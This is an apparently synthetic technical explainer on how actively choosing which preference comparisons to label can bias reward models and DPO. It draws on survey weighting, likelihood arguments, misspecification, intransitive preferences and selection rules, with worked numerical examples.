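# Correcting distortions in reward models trained on actively selected preference data

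## Reward models, preference labels and choosing what to label

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring the response. To train it, developers show a person two responses to the same prompt, record which one the person prefers, and adjust the model until its scores predict such choices. They then train a language model to produce responses that score highly, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Meta used it for Llama 2.

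Human preference labels cost money, so developers have a reason to pay only for those that will improve the model most. Active learning methods use the current model to help choose which examples people label next. As a result, the labelled examples no longer resemble the full range of cases that the model has to handle. Survey statisticians have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they often interview far more people from one group than its share of the population, and they have a theory of how to correct for the imbalance.

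### From a rater's choice to a score

Each data point is a comparison in which a rater sees one prompt with two candidate responses and picks one. The rater may be a person or an AI judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

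Training usually uses only that choice. Some labelling interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers one response, for instance on an eight-point scale with no tie. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey, developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary label. Lambert also points out that the preferred response may not be a good answer, since both responses may be wrong and the label records only which was better.

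To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of responses A and B to the same prompt. The model takes the probability that a rater prefers A to be the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

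Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

Training then minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made, averaged over the $n$ labelled comparisons:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^{+}$ the response the rater chose and $y_i^{-}$ the one the rater rejected.

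In an invented example, a reward model partway through training scores the Ramaphosa answer at 1.2 and the Zuma answer at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model assigns probability $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$ to the rater's choice, Ramaphosa, and the loss on this comparison is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. A gradient step of size 1, taken directly on the two scores, raises the Ramaphosa score and lowers the Zuma score by 0.31, the probability the model had assigned to the Zuma answer. The scores become 1.51 and 0.09, the probability of the observed choice rises to 0.81, and the loss falls to 0.22. If the rater had picked "Jacob Zuma" instead, the loss would have been 1.17 and each score would have moved by 0.69 in the other direction, because the step is larger when the model assigns a lower probability to the observed choice.

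The best gap between the two scores is finite as long as raters disagree. If 69 raters in 100 prefer the first answer, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 0.8, the logarithm of 69/31. If 90 in 100 prefer it, the best gap is 2.2. A score difference therefore measures how a population of raters splits, on a logarithmic scale, and it depends on who those raters are.

A single score has no meaning on its own. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the preference probabilities, so comparisons can determine only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress.

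Unlike the worked example, a real reward model does not store a separate score for each response. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer, and add a small component that turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and response into a number. For a model such as LLaMA 7B, that representation is a list of 4,096 numbers. If developers freeze the representation and train only the added component, training is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' representations. More often they train the entire network. Either way, all the scores come from the same parameters, so a label about South African politics also shifts the scores of responses that no rater has compared. This sharing is why thousands of labels can be enough to score any response, and why the choice of comparisons can alter the reward for responses very different from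 those compared.

### From the scores to the language model

Once they have a reward model, developers adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. They do not let it chase the score without restraint. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model under training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the version from which training began, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart. The number $\tau$ sets the price of drifting. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the traditional way to pursue this objective approximately.

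In the exact solution, the new model's probability for a response is proportional to the old probability times $e^{r/\tau}$. If the original model found two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.8, the trained model would produce the higher-scoring one about 2.2 times as often at $\tau = 1$, and about 3,000 times as often at $\tau = 0.1$. An error of 0.8 in the reward has the same effect as a true difference of 0.8, so small distortions in the scores can cause large distortions in behaviour. Liu and colleagues add that training moves the language model towards responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, where the scores have the least support.

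Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO). Its derivation rearranges the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the trained model's probabilities. The reward of a response equals $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison share the prompt, so that term cancels. Substituting the remainder into the Bradley–Terry probability gives the same log loss as before, with the language model's log-probabilities in place of scores. Lambert lists Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the open models trained with DPO, while NVIDIA's Nemotron models went through RLHF pipelines that use both human and AI feedback. Because the loss is the same, a skewed set of comparisons is as much a concern for DPO as for an explicit reward model.

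For mathematics and code, developers can often check an answer automatically and reward correctness instead of using preference data. Helpfulness, tone and most safety questions can't be checked this way, so developers still depend on somebody's judgment of which response is better.

### Choosing what to label

Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single preference label costs from about 1 dollar to more than 10 from a human, and less than one cent from a frontier AI model. Ten thousand comparisons would therefore cost from about 10,000 to more than 100,000 dollars with people, and under 100 dollars with an AI judge. He puts even a smaller contract with a data vendor at roughly 500,000 dollars. Specialist work adds to the expense. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives the example of medical assistance, where each label may need an expert's knowledge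 and careful thought.

AI labels are cheap, so collecting fewer of them saves little money. But AI judges have consistent biases of their own, and the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The financial case for choosing comparisons carefully therefore applies to human labels, especially those from experts.

The standard set-up is pool-based. Developers begin with a pool of unlabelled comparisons, which are cheap because language models can generate responses by the million. Truong, in *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford, contrasts this with a stream-based set-up, in which candidates arrive one at a time and vanish unless somebody labels them on the spot. With a pool, the work goes round in a loop:

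1. Score the pool. The current reward model computes, for every unlabelled comparison, a number meant to capture how much its label would teach.
2. Label the top items. Raters see the comparisons with the highest numbers, and only those.
3. Refit. Developers train the reward model again on all the labels collected so far, and return to the first step until the budget runs out.

The selection rule is the procedure that decides which comparisons go to raters. A very simple rule picks the comparison whose predicted chance of either response winning is closest to 0.5. If the model gives the first response in three comparisons a 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 chance of winning, the rule picks the comparison with 0.6. Many other rules exist, and they select quite different comparisons. Refitting the model on the new labels changes its predictions for the rest of the pool, so the next selection depends on how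 raters answered earlier comparisons. In practice developers would choose a batch at a time. That would suit vendors' delivery schedules, since according to Lambert they deliver human labels in weekly instalments, typically over six weeks.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) runs this loop at full scale. In each round, 30 open-weight language models answer every prompt in a batch. A reward model then predicts a score for each answer and estimates its own uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several small networks that share one large frozen network. The selection rule picks two of the 30 answers, a judge says which is better, and the reward model trains on the enlarged dataset before the next batch. The researchers used a large language model as the judge to keep the experiments affordable and repeatable. They report results at least as good as those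 from fixed datasets, with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data.

In this design every prompt gets exactly one comparison, so the mix of prompts doesn't change. The rule chooses which of the 435 possible response pairs to compare for each prompt. In Zhao and Jun's setup, each prompt instead comes with two fixed responses, and the algorithm chooses which prompts to send to raters. Other methods choose the rater, sending a comparison to the person whose answer should be most informative. Selection can therefore skew the mix of prompts, response pairs or people, sometimes more than one at once. This skew should be measured against the target distribution, which is the mix of prompts, pairs and people that the learned reward is supposed to represent.

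It is hard to tell how much the large companies rely on active selection for their human labels. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and as of 2026 he knows of no open model whose makers have released both their full human preference data and their collection methods. The research literature on active selection is large, but it is not a reliable guide to what the companies do.

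### A sample with known probabilities

A survey statistician also has a long list of units and money to examine only a few of them. The traditional solution is to choose them at random. Statistics Canada's *Sampling*, part of the agency's quality guidelines, defines a probability sample as one drawn at random from a list of the population, called a frame, so that every unit has a known and positive chance of selection. That chance is the unit's inclusion probability. The alternative is to pick units by judgment. Statistics Canada's *Sample design* describes this as quick and cheap, but generalising from such a sample requires assuming that it is representative, and that assumption is often false.

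The chances of selection have to be known, but they do not have to be equal. For example, say a country has 10,000 adults, with 1,000 in the North and 9,000 in the South, and a pollster wants to estimate support for a new railway both nationally and in the North alone. A sample of 200 with equal chances would contain only about 20 northerners, so the pollster instead draws 100 people at random from each region. Every northerner then has a 1 in 10 chance of an interview, and every southerner a 1 in 90 chance. If 60 of the northerners and 40 of the southerners say yes, the raw result is 100 out of 200, or 50%. This is wrong for the country as a whole because half the sample comes from a tenth of the population. Each northerner in the sample stands for 10 adults and each southerner for 90, so the estimate should be 600 plus 3,600 supporters out of 10,000, or 42%.

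Pollsters routinely oversample small groups and then weight the results to compensate. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* describes a 2014 survey of religion in the United States in which researchers interviewed 316 Wyoming residents instead of the roughly 63 that a plain design would have produced. Wyoming residents made up 0.9% of respondents but 0.2% of the population, so the researchers weighted them back down to their true share. This weighting removes the imbalance the pollsters created on purpose, but does not by itself correct for people who refuse to answer.

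The over-sampling in the imaginary poll distorted the result only because the two regions disagreed. If 42% of people in each had supported the railway, the raw figure would have been right without any correction. Similarly, a lopsided choice of comparisons may be harmless to a reward model if some setting of its parameters reproduces raters' true preference probabilities everywhere. Zhao and Jun, like many who study active selection, assume that such a setting exists, but this may not hold for real preferences. The first question is therefore when selection biases the learned reward, and in which direction.

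The other question is whether known selection probabilities can correct that bias, as they did for the railway poll, and how much the correction would reduce precision. The pollster could correct the result because drawing lots had fixed everyone's chance of selection in advance. A loop that always labels the top-scoring comparisons has no such randomness, so a comparison below the cut-off has no chance of being selected. To use the pollster's method, developers would have to add some randomness to the selection rule and record the resulting probabilities.

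## When the choice of comparisons changes the learned reward

Most people who use active learning fit their model to the selected labels without correcting for how they were selected. In *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) looked at papers that cited a well-known 2017 method and applied neural networks to actively selected images. Of the 15 most cited, two mentioned that selection causes bias, and none addressed it.

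One argument for leaving the bias uncorrected rests on three premises. First, the selection rule uses only prompts, responses and labels already collected, so it has no further information about how the next rater will answer. Second, some setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true preference probabilities. Third, the labelled comparisons cover everything in the target distribution. If all three hold, the model will learn the true preferences given enough labels, however lopsided the selection. On this argument, active selection is ignorable for the learned reward, meaning that an analyst can leave it out of the analysis without biasing the result.

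The logic is sound, but the premises can fail separately and the failures have different consequences.

### Why the selection rule drops out of the likelihood

Write $z_t$ for the comparison that a rater saw at step $t$, $c_t$ for the rater's choice, and $\theta$ for the parameters of the reward model. The probability of the whole record of selections and answers is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} s(z_t \mid z_1, c_1, \ldots, z_{t-1}, c_{t-1}) \; p_\theta(c_t \mid z_t),$$

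where $s$ is the chance that the selection rule picks $z_t$ given everything so far. The rule may lean heavily on the current reward model, but developers computed that model from earlier labels, so $s$ does not contain the unknown $\theta$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which the $s$ terms are constants. What remains is the ordinary log loss. Minimising it gives the same answer as if somebody had fixed the list of comparisons in advance.

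This is an instance of the likelihood principle, which holds that inference should depend on the data only through the likelihood. Suppose a coin gives seven heads and three tails. Under this principle, the inference is the same whether the experimenter planned ten tosses or planned to stop at the third tail, because the likelihood is proportional to $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$ either way. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, derived Bayesian criteria for choosing informative measurements. He noticed that such choices produce an unrepresentative sample but, as Farquhar and colleagues recount, dismissed the worry by appealing to the likelihood principle.

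The reply is that the principle assumes the model is correct. Lecture notes on the principle from APTS, a training programme for doctoral students in statistics, begin by assuming that the model is true and only $\theta$ is unknown. Farquhar's later thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), makes the same objection to MacKay's defence, which needs a well-specified model. MacKay himself warns in his abstract that all his criteria assume a correct hypothesis space, "which may prove to be their main weakness".

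The algebra also assumes that selection doesn't depend on the new answer. An ordinary active learning loop satisfies this, since it picks the comparison before anyone has labelled it. The assumption fails when the answer affects whether the comparison is recorded or kept. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer response A and 30 prefer B, but half of those who prefer B skip the question. The record then shows 70 choices for A and 15 for B, or 82% for A, and the fitted score gap rises from 0.85 to 1.54. Similarly, if a developer asks two raters and keeps only the comparisons on which they agree, the expected split among those kept is 49 to 9, which doubles the original score gap. A more flexible reward model doesn't help in either case, because the recorded answers no longer reflect what raters prefer.

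Selection can also depend on information that developers have but the reward model's inputs leave out. If developers favour conversations that users flagged, and raters judge flagged conversations differently even when the text is the same, then prompts and responses alone no longer account for the selection. Choosing particular raters causes the same problem when the model's inputs don't identify the rater.

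### A wrong average, a wrong parameter and a poor guess

Active selection can cause three problems in a reward model, and a model can have one without the others. People often say that active selection "biases" a model without specifying what it biases.

The average loss on the labelled comparisons can misstate the average loss on the pool, even when the model's predictions are exact. Suppose half the comparisons in a pool split raters 50/50 and the other half split them 90/10. A reward model that predicts both splits exactly has a loss of 0.69 on the close calls and 0.33 on the clear ones, so its average over the pool is 0.51. If the selection rule sends only close calls to raters, the labelled average is 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues measured this bias with a neural network of about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits. The uncorrected average overstated the loss because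 their selection rule favoured the hardest images.

Training can also settle on the wrong parameters. It minimises the average loss over the labelled comparisons, so if different parameters minimise the average over the whole pool, more labels chosen the same way will not help. For a perfect model, the same parameters minimise both averages, even though the averages themselves differ. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated the problem by fitting a straight line to curved data. Their selection rule oversampled unusual points, and the fitted line tilted away from the one they would have obtained by labelling the whole pool.

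Finally, the model can be inaccurate where it has few labels. This can happen with a perfectly adequate model, and the errors need not lean in any particular direction. They are mostly a matter of too little information, and labels in the neglected region reduce them. (Overfitting, which large networks add to all of this, is a separate source of error that also arises under random sampling.)

When a model has the wrong form, its best-fitting parameter can depend on which inputs were sampled. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an outcome whose true average is $x^2$. Suppose $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An analyst who fits $\beta x^2$ gets $\beta = 1$ from any part of that range, given enough data, and can safely extrapolate to the rest. An analyst who fits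 $\beta x$ gets 1.5 from the full range but 0.75 from data between 0 and 1. Each value is the best fit to its own data, but the second predicts poorly near $x = 2$.

Sloman and colleagues then simulated adaptive experiments in which the true curve was quadratic and the analyst fitted a line, a quadratic or a cubic. Only the line is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true curve. The cubic is more flexible than necessary but can reproduce it. The bias from selection depended on misspecification and was larger when the misspecification was worse. It was smaller when the analyst assumed noisier observations. The same pattern appeared in a simulated preference-learning experiment.

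In their linear case, the most informative next measurement does not depend on any outcome observed so far. The design is therefore the same whether the model is right or badly wrong, and nothing in the labelling loop directs it back towards the points that would expose the error. This doesn't carry over exactly to reward models, because their selection rules do react to labels. But those rules still use the model to estimate which comparisons are informative, so if the model is confidently wrong about a region, the rule may never sample it.

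### What the fit converges to

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) use a short derivation to show exactly where the choice of comparisons enters the learned reward.

Take one comparison: a prompt $x$ and two different responses $y$ and $y'$. Let $\omega$ be the true probability that a rater prefers $y$, and let $q_\theta = \sigma(r_\theta(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y'))$ be the probability that the reward model predicts. The rater picks $y$ with probability $\omega$, which costs the model $-\log q_\theta$, and picks $y'$ otherwise, which costs $-\log(1-q_\theta)$. The expected loss is

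$$-\omega \log q_\theta - (1-\omega)\log(1-q_\theta).$$

Adding and subtracting $\omega\log\omega + (1-\omega)\log(1-\omega)$ splits this into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\omega\log\omega-(1-\omega)\log(1-\omega)}_{H(\omega)} \;+\; \underbrace{\omega\log\frac{\omega}{q_\theta}+(1-\omega)\log\frac{1-\omega}{1-q_\theta}}_{\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,q_\theta)}.$$

The entropy $H(\omega)$ measures how much raters disagree, and no reward model can reduce it. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the probabilities $\omega$ and $q_\theta$ for a single choice, which is zero when $q_\theta = \omega$ and positive otherwise.

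Now average over the comparisons in the training set. Write $\tilde P$ for the distribution of those comparisons, which records how often each prompt and pair occurs regardless of who won. The expected training loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[H(\omega)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,q_\theta)\big].$$

Only the last term depends on $\theta$, so the fit minimises the gap between predicted and true preferences, averaged over the comparisons that developers collected. If the labels are honest answers to the comparisons shown, the selection rule affects the result only through $\tilde P$.

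If some $\theta$ brings the divergence to zero on every comparison, it is a minimiser whatever $\tilde P$ is, because an average of zeros is zero under any weighting. The harmless-selection argument applies to this case. If no such $\theta$ exists, the model must have errors on some comparisons, and minimising the average divergence allows larger errors where $\tilde P$ is small. Statisticians call the result a KL projection, meaning the closest the model can get to the truth when closeness is measured on the collected comparisons.

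To test the projection, Pukdee and colleagues built two synthetic sets of preferences with the same projection, one that scores could represent exactly and one perturbed so that they could not. As the number of training comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned scores, measured against the shared projection, fell from about 0.24 to 0.10 for the representable preferences and from 0.25 to 0.07 for the perturbed ones. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the representable case, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points in the perturbed case. There, the extra data brought the model closer to a projection that could not reproduce the true preferences.

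*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO solution also depends on how responses are sampled unless true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that this dependence persists even with unlimited data.

### One coefficient for caution

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A developer is training a reward model for an assistant that answers everyday and medical prompts. Each comparison pairs a cautious response with a direct one. For everyday prompts, which make up 90% of use, raters favour the cautious response 30% of the time. For medical prompts, which make up the other 10%, they favour it 80% of the time.

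The reward model has a single parameter $b$, the bonus it gives for caution on any prompt. It therefore predicts the same probability, $\sigma(b)$, that the cautious response wins in every comparison. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives a simple condition: $\sigma(b)$ must equal the overall share of choices that went to the cautious response. With labels in proportion to use, that share is

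$$0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.35,$$

so $b = \log(0.35/0.65) = -0.62$. The model learns a mild preference for directness.

Suppose instead that the selection rule sends raters equal numbers of everyday and medical prompts. The share becomes $0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.80 = 0.55$, and $b = \log(0.55/0.45) = +0.20$. Every rater has answered honestly and nobody has changed their mind, yet the model now rewards caution. The table applies the divergence formula to the two predictions:

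| Predicted share for the cautious response | Divergence on everyday prompts | Divergence on medical prompts | Average, 90/10 mix | Average, 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.006 | 0.426 | 0.048 | 0.216 |
| 55% | 0.127 | 0.138 | 0.128 | 0.133 |

Predicting 35% is nearly right for everyday prompts and very wrong for medical ones, so its average loss is low only when medical prompts are rare. When half the prompts are medical, the fit moves to a compromise that is mediocre on both.

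In a model this small, selection biases the coefficient towards the preferences of whichever group it over-represents. If medical prompts supply a fraction $m$ of the labels, the learned coefficient is $\log\frac{0.3+0.5m}{0.7-0.5m}$, which crosses zero at $m = 0.4$. No such general rule exists for models with many parameters, because correcting an error on one kind of comparison can raise or lower the scores of another kind.

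The developer wouldn't notice anything wrong from the training loss either. On the 50/50 labels, the model with $b = +0.20$ has an average loss of 0.688, slightly better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. On the prompts users send, its loss is 0.728, worse than a coin toss. The average loss on the labelled data is therefore an underestimate here, whereas in the handwritten-digit experiment it was an overestimate.

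Training a language model on this reward makes the difference larger. If the original model was equally likely to give either response and the penalty for drifting from it is $\tau = 0.1$, a coefficient of $-0.62$ makes the trained model give the direct response about 490 times as often as the cautious one. A coefficient of $+0.20$ makes it give the cautious response about 7 times as often as the direct one, including on the everyday prompts where 70% of choices went the other way. No single coefficient can accurately represent what raters want, and the 90/10 fit is only the best this reward model can do for the actual mix of use.

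Now give the reward model two caution coefficients, $b_E$ for everyday prompts and $b_M$ for medical ones. The average loss separates into

$$(1-m)\,L_E(b_E) + m\,L_M(b_M),$$

where $L_E$ and $L_M$ are the average losses within each type of prompt. The fraction $m$ multiplies each loss without moving its minimum. The best values are $b_E = \log(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$ and $b_M = \log(0.8/0.2) = +1.39$, whether medical prompts supply 10% of the labels or 50% or 90%. The bias has gone, though the selection rule is the same and so are the labels. Ignorability is thus a property of the selection and the model together, and it makes little sense to ask whether a selection rule is biased without knowing which model will learn from the labels.

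A real reward model reads the prompt and can presumably recognise a medical question, so this particular failure looks avoidable. The example stands in for any distinction that matters to raters but that the model cannot express. If developers freeze the representation, it must already contain something like "cautious answer to a medical question" as a usable direction. A developer who can't add the missing distinction can instead reweight the labels to the 90/10 mix, which would restore the coefficient of $-0.62$.

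DPO has a version of this problem in which the restricted model is the language model itself. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses. When comparisons between the first two responses far outnumber the others, DPO learns the desired reward. With different proportions, it can learn the opposite reward or leave the language model unchanged, even though every pair has labels. Ordinary RLHF would have improved the same language model if a separate reward model had first learned the true reward accurately.

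### Preferences that no scores can reproduce

Adding parameters fixes the problem in the caution example. However, some preferences are impossible for any reward model to represent, because differences between scores have to add up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 2, A has to beat C by 3.

People's choices need not add up in this way, even when every individual is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives a case with three raters and three responses. One rater ranks the responses A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A, so no set of scores, one for each response, can reproduce all three majorities.

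Munos and colleagues prove that whenever Bradley–Terry scores fail to match the true preferences, the best scores depend on which responses people compare. Suppose developers draw both responses independently from a distribution $\pi$, and the reward model is free to give every response its own score. Setting the derivative with respect to each score to zero yields

$$P(y \text{ beats a draw from } \pi) = P_{\text{BT}}(y \text{ beats a draw from } \pi)$$

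for every response $y$ that $\pi$ can produce. The fitted scores thus get each response's average win rate right, even if they get individual pairings wrong. Now suppose they mispredict the pairing of $y$ with $y'$, and developers begin to sample $y'$ more often while thinning out all the other responses equally. The mispredicted pairing then counts for more in $y$'s average, the old scores no longer match that average, and the fit has to change. The theorem guarantees that some change of sampling moves the scores. It doesn't say that every change does, or that the movement is large.

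Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example in which the choice of comparisons reverses a ranking. Three responses, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters have limited attention. They easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages are subtle. The log-odds that a rater prefers the better response are $\varepsilon$ for A over B, $\varepsilon$ for A over C, and $5\varepsilon$ for B over C. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, so the majority prefers the better response in every pair.

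With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B first, although A is better and most raters prefer A to B. Munos and colleagues showed that fitted scores follow average win rates under equal sampling. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, for an average of 64%. B's average is higher because it beats C more often than A does.

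Suppose developers instead draw A and B three times as often as C. Then 60% of the comparisons are between A and B, and 20% are between C and each of the others. Refitting gives rewards of 1.14 for A, 0.95 for B and 0 for C, which restores the correct order. At this value of $\varepsilon$, the order of A and B changes when comparisons between them make up about 42% of the labels. An active selection rule could easily push the share above or below that level, since it might favour closely matched pairs like this one or avoid them.

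Oversampling close pairs helped here because the fit had got A against B wrong. It corrected that pair by letting the model fit the other two less well, so this result does not show that doing so helps in general. Xing also shows that comparison data alone cannot, in general, separate a response's true value from how easily raters notice that value, so the developer could not tell from the labels which ranking was correct.

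Xing's test for whether scores can represent a set of preferences adds up the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons. Such scores exist if and only if every sum is zero. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives $\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon - \varepsilon = 5\varepsilon$. Applied to human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of language models, the test found loop sums larger than sampling noise would produce. The misfit therefore exists in real data, but ranking reversals need not be common, because a reversal also requires two responses with similar fitted scores.

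Many preference datasets don't allow the test within a single prompt. If each prompt has only one labelled pair, as in ActiveUltraFeedback, there is no loop to add up, and a flexible enough model could match every observed preference. The misfit then appears across prompts, through the shared parameters, where it is harder to detect. Pukdee and colleagues suggest looking at how the pairs were produced. Bradley–Terry scores can represent the preferences exactly if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses arise independently of each other. That condition fails when somebody wrote the better response by editing the worse one, so a model of such data may be misspecified.

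Another option is to stop giving each response a single score. Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes both responses together and predicts which one wins. An ideal model of this sort can represent circular preferences, so its predictions for the pairs it has seen don't depend on how often each pair occurred. They acknowledge that a model trained on limited data may still be more accurate where it has more labels. Because this approach leaves no reward to maximise, they instead search for a language model whose responses no rival model would beat more than half the time.

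### Comparisons with few labels or none

Even an adequate model needs training data that covers enough of the target distribution. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when Bradley–Terry scores can represent the true preferences, the best fit recovers them, but only for comparisons that occur in the training data. In the caution example with two coefficients, a selection rule that never picks a medical prompt leaves $b_M$ undetermined. The training loss is the same at $b_M = -5$ and $b_M = +5$, so the learned value depends on the starting values or the details of the training procedure.

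Shared parameters can fill such gaps. As long as score differences add up, labels comparing A with B and B with C determine the score difference between A and C, even if no one compares those two directly. Pukdee and colleagues measure how well this works with a quantity they call connectivity. For each pair of candidate reward functions, they divide how much the score differences disagree on the collected comparisons by how much the functions disagree on the target distribution. Connectivity is the smallest of these ratios. It is zero if two candidates agree on every labelled comparison but disagree on the target distribution, in which case no number of labels of that kind can decide between them. Their error bound is inversely proportional to connectivity.

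The simulations varied how the losing responses were chosen, from very poor to nearly as good as the winners. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Low connectivity went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. A rule that labels only the closest contests could therefore damage a reward model even when the model is correctly specified.

They also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all four models on prompts from one of them, UltraFeedback:

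| Training data | Connectivity to the test set (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that concentrate on safety have the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy, which fits the theory. But there are only four datasets, and they differ in raters and sources as well as prompts. SHP has the highest connectivity but not the highest accuracy, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to the smaller score gaps it produces. PKU-SafeRLHF has slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. The figures support the claim that labels from the wrong region reduce accuracy, but they can't be used to predict by how much.

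Poor coverage and misspecification need different remedies. If only 50 of 10,000 labels are medical, the developer with two coefficients has an imprecise estimate of $b_M$ and should buy more medical labels. If the developer with one coefficient bought another million labels in the same proportions, they would only estimate the same compromise more precisely.

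## What informativeness rules select too often

Selection rules over-represent different comparisons depending on how they score informativeness. Some give the highest scores to comparisons where the reward model predicts that raters will split evenly, some to kinds of comparisons that have few labels so far, and some to comparisons where one response looks far better than the other. Two developers using different rules could each label the 1,000 "most informative" comparisons in the same pool and have hardly any in common.

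### Four kinds of score

Suppose the reward model gives the first response a probability $p$ of winning. The entropy $H(p)$, which measured disagreement among raters in the expected loss, can also measure the uncertainty of this prediction. It is highest, at 0.69, when $p = 0.5$, and falls to 0.33 at $p = 0.9$. Selecting the pairs with the highest entropy therefore means picking those with predictions closest to 0.5, which over-selects near-ties. A prediction of 0.5 has the same entropy whether the two responses are equally good, raters are divided, or the model has learned nothing about the subject.

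Informativeness can also refer to the entropy of the language model's own output. A method by Muldrew and colleagues, as *CoAct* (2026) describes it, picks the prompts for which this entropy is highest. The language model could answer these prompts in many ways, but raters won't necessarily disagree about the answers.

Expected information gain separates ignorance from an even split. Developers train several networks on the same labels, obtain a prediction $p_k$ from each of the $K$ networks, and compute

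$$G = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction. If the networks agree, $G$ is zero whatever they agree on. The rule therefore over-selects comparisons unlike those already labelled, such as rare topics and odd formats. InfoMax, one of the rules that Melikidze and colleagues tested in ActiveUltraFeedback, works in a similar way. It takes the pair with the widest range between the highest and lowest plausible probability of winning.

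For a reward model that is linear in a frozen representation, the theory of experimental design offers a more exact score. Let $x$ be the difference between the representations of the two responses. The Fisher information matrix $M = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top$ measures how precisely the labels determine the model's parameters in each direction. A D-optimal design chooses comparisons that make the determinant of $M$ as large as possible. One more comparison multiplies that determinant by

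$$1 + p(1-p)\,x^\top M^{-1} x.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest for near-ties. The rest of the expression is largest for pairs whose responses differ a lot in directions that earlier labels covered poorly. These two criteria conflict, because responses that differ a lot usually have different scores. With a single feature, the whole expression is largest at a predicted score gap of 2.4, where 92% of raters would choose the same response. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) likewise recommends comparisons that explore the representation and have moderate reward differences. A Fisher-information rule therefore selects too many pairs of very different responses, possibly a long answer and a short one.

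Which score works best can change as labels accumulate. When Zhao and Jun trained reward models on Anthropic's HH dataset in batches of 50 comparisons, D-optimal design did well early but then improved little. Picking near-ties lagged at the start, when the model was presumably poor at identifying them, but later caught up with the method Zhao and Jun propose.

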